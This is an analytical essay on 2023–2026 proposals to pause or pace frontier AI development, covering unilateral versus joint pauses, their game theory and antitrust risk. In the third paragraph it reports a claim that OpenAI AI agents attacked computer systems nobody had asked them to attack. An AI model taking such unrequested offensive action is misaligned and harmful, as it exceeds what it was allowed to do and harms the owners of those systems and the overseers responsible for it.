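In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead suggests that none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei argues that a pause then made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

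By 2026, some leading companies wanted at least the option of slowing down. In an essay on AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, did not commit themselves to using those tools.

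Amodei went further in September and wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, then limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but not to the other two. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and Axios reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

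On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps requires a company to slow down, but auditors could later help verify an agreement to do so.

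On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend). Smaller-scale research would continue, and Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model to improve others. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of what such measures would achieve.

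| Measure | Median delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By contrast, the group estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, whereas a waiting period interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. The figures in the table assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison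 between measures is more informative than the exact dates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. Stating that intent is different from postponing a training run. A rival that postponed one might not announce it, and outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary one. Even if rivals slow down in the coming months, it will be hard to show that Anthropic's example was the reason, since they are also preparing for the accord's deadlines.

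### Stopping alone

While the companies discussed a joint slowdown, their critics argued about whether a company should stop without one. In *Against SURA*, Alexander attacks a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters think that companies worried about AI should stop, and that their worried employees should resign, even if everyone else keeps racing, according to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

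Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but considers it unlikely. If it fails, the fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that take the danger most seriously stay ahead and use their lead to make their systems safer. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander argues that stopping unilaterally would make Plan C much less likely to succeed and may not make Plan A more likely.

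In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replied on 3 November that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one leading company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and invites others to join. If they don't, it starts training again.

In RAND's payoffs, two companies that are racing each get 50. If one stops and its rival follows, both get 60. If the rival keeps racing, the company that stopped loses 4 from a short pause or 16 from stopping for good, and the rival gains the same amount.

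| | Company gets if rival ignores it | Rival gets by ignoring it | Chance of being followed that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pause | 46 | 54 | Above 29% |
| Stopping for good | 34 | 66 | Above 62% |

The rival's payoffs matter even more than the smaller loss. If the other company has stopped for good, the rival does better by racing (66) than by joining (60). If the pause will soon end, the rival does better by joining, since ignoring the pause brings only 54. So a company that threatens to resume gives its rival a reason to stop, but only if the rival believes the threat and if inspections discourage cheating later.

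Alexander's argument is strong against a company stopping permanently when its rivals care only about winning, but it does not refute the case for a temporary pause. Irving says Alexander admits deep in the post that he does not address the best version of the idea. A temporary pause could still fail if even a few months' delay made a company lose its lead for good, or if investors and researchers left as soon as the pause began.

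A company could also avoid any loss by promising to pause only if others do. Irving disputes that such a promise is always easier to obtain than an unconditional pause. A company that stops its own training can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. To keep a conditional promise, it must decide whether its rivals have done enough, often from ambiguous evidence about their behaviour and intentions. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. Anthropic's offer has this problem, because someone would have to decide which developers are near the frontier and what counts as verifiable. And if every company promises to pause after the others, they may all keep waiting.

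But Irving's plan also requires a similar judgement when the pause ends. If one rival has cut its training by half and another has done nothing, the company that paused must decide whether to resume, and its investors will urge it to say that no rival followed. A fixed end date, with an extension only if named rivals accept named limits, would leave less room for argument. Anthropic's six-week delay is a weak test of Irving's plan, because so much of the company's research continues.

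Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, since each depends on the "good guys" getting there first. The objection is strong when several companies each consider themselves the most careful, because at most one can be right but all of them would accelerate under Plan C. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. The dispute is then mainly about what a careful company should do when both kinds of pause have failed.

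Lifland recommends something like Irving's plan, applied to a whole country. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone would not be enough. Amodei, by contrast, believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

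### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

Under American antitrust law, courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause the same way. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help prove that the companies had made an agreement.

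| Arrangement | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs separately with a common auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops others |
| Companies sign a pact with one another | High |

Safety might not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's claim that competition on price would endanger the public, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the industry. But a company would still risk years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm.

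Less ambitious cooperation also carries some antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information. A related article in Lawfare proposes legal protection for responsible cooperation, and official guidance stating that courts should weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against any harm to competition. The surest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. The White House accord cannot provide that protection while its commitments remain voluntary.

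A law would still be open to the charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's November proposals. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that letting the government block models that fail safety tests would restrict open-source competitors. Karpf accepts that racing for profit is dangerous but argues that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

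Anthropic's interest in a slowdown doesn't make the danger less real, and employees of several rival companies also signed the July letter. It is more useful to ask how a particular rule would change the companies' relative positions. Suppose a leader earns 100 a year from its current models and a follower earns 50, and each spends 60 on developing new ones. Two kinds of slowdown would each halve that spending.

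| | Leader's yearly profit | Follower's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | −10 |
| Every company stops where it is | 70 | 20 |
| Common ceiling, and the follower catches up | 45 | 45 |

If every company stops where it is, the leader keeps its advantage and saves money, while customers wait longer for better models. Under a common ceiling, the follower can match the leader's present models, and the two then share sales of 150 equally. They may also cut prices, passing some of the savings to customers. A ceiling is therefore much harder to use as a cartel, though the leader has less reason to propose it. Amodei's waiting period would work partly like a ceiling if regulators compared each new model with the best one already in use, because it would then hold back the leader more than the companies behind it.

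A government could also tax part of what the companies save while they wait, and spend the money on safety research or a public fund. If it wanted the companies' consent, it would have to leave them better off than they would be in a race, but it could impose a compulsory limit without doing so. The companies should remain free to compete on price and service, since a limit on dangerous development does not justify agreements on prices.
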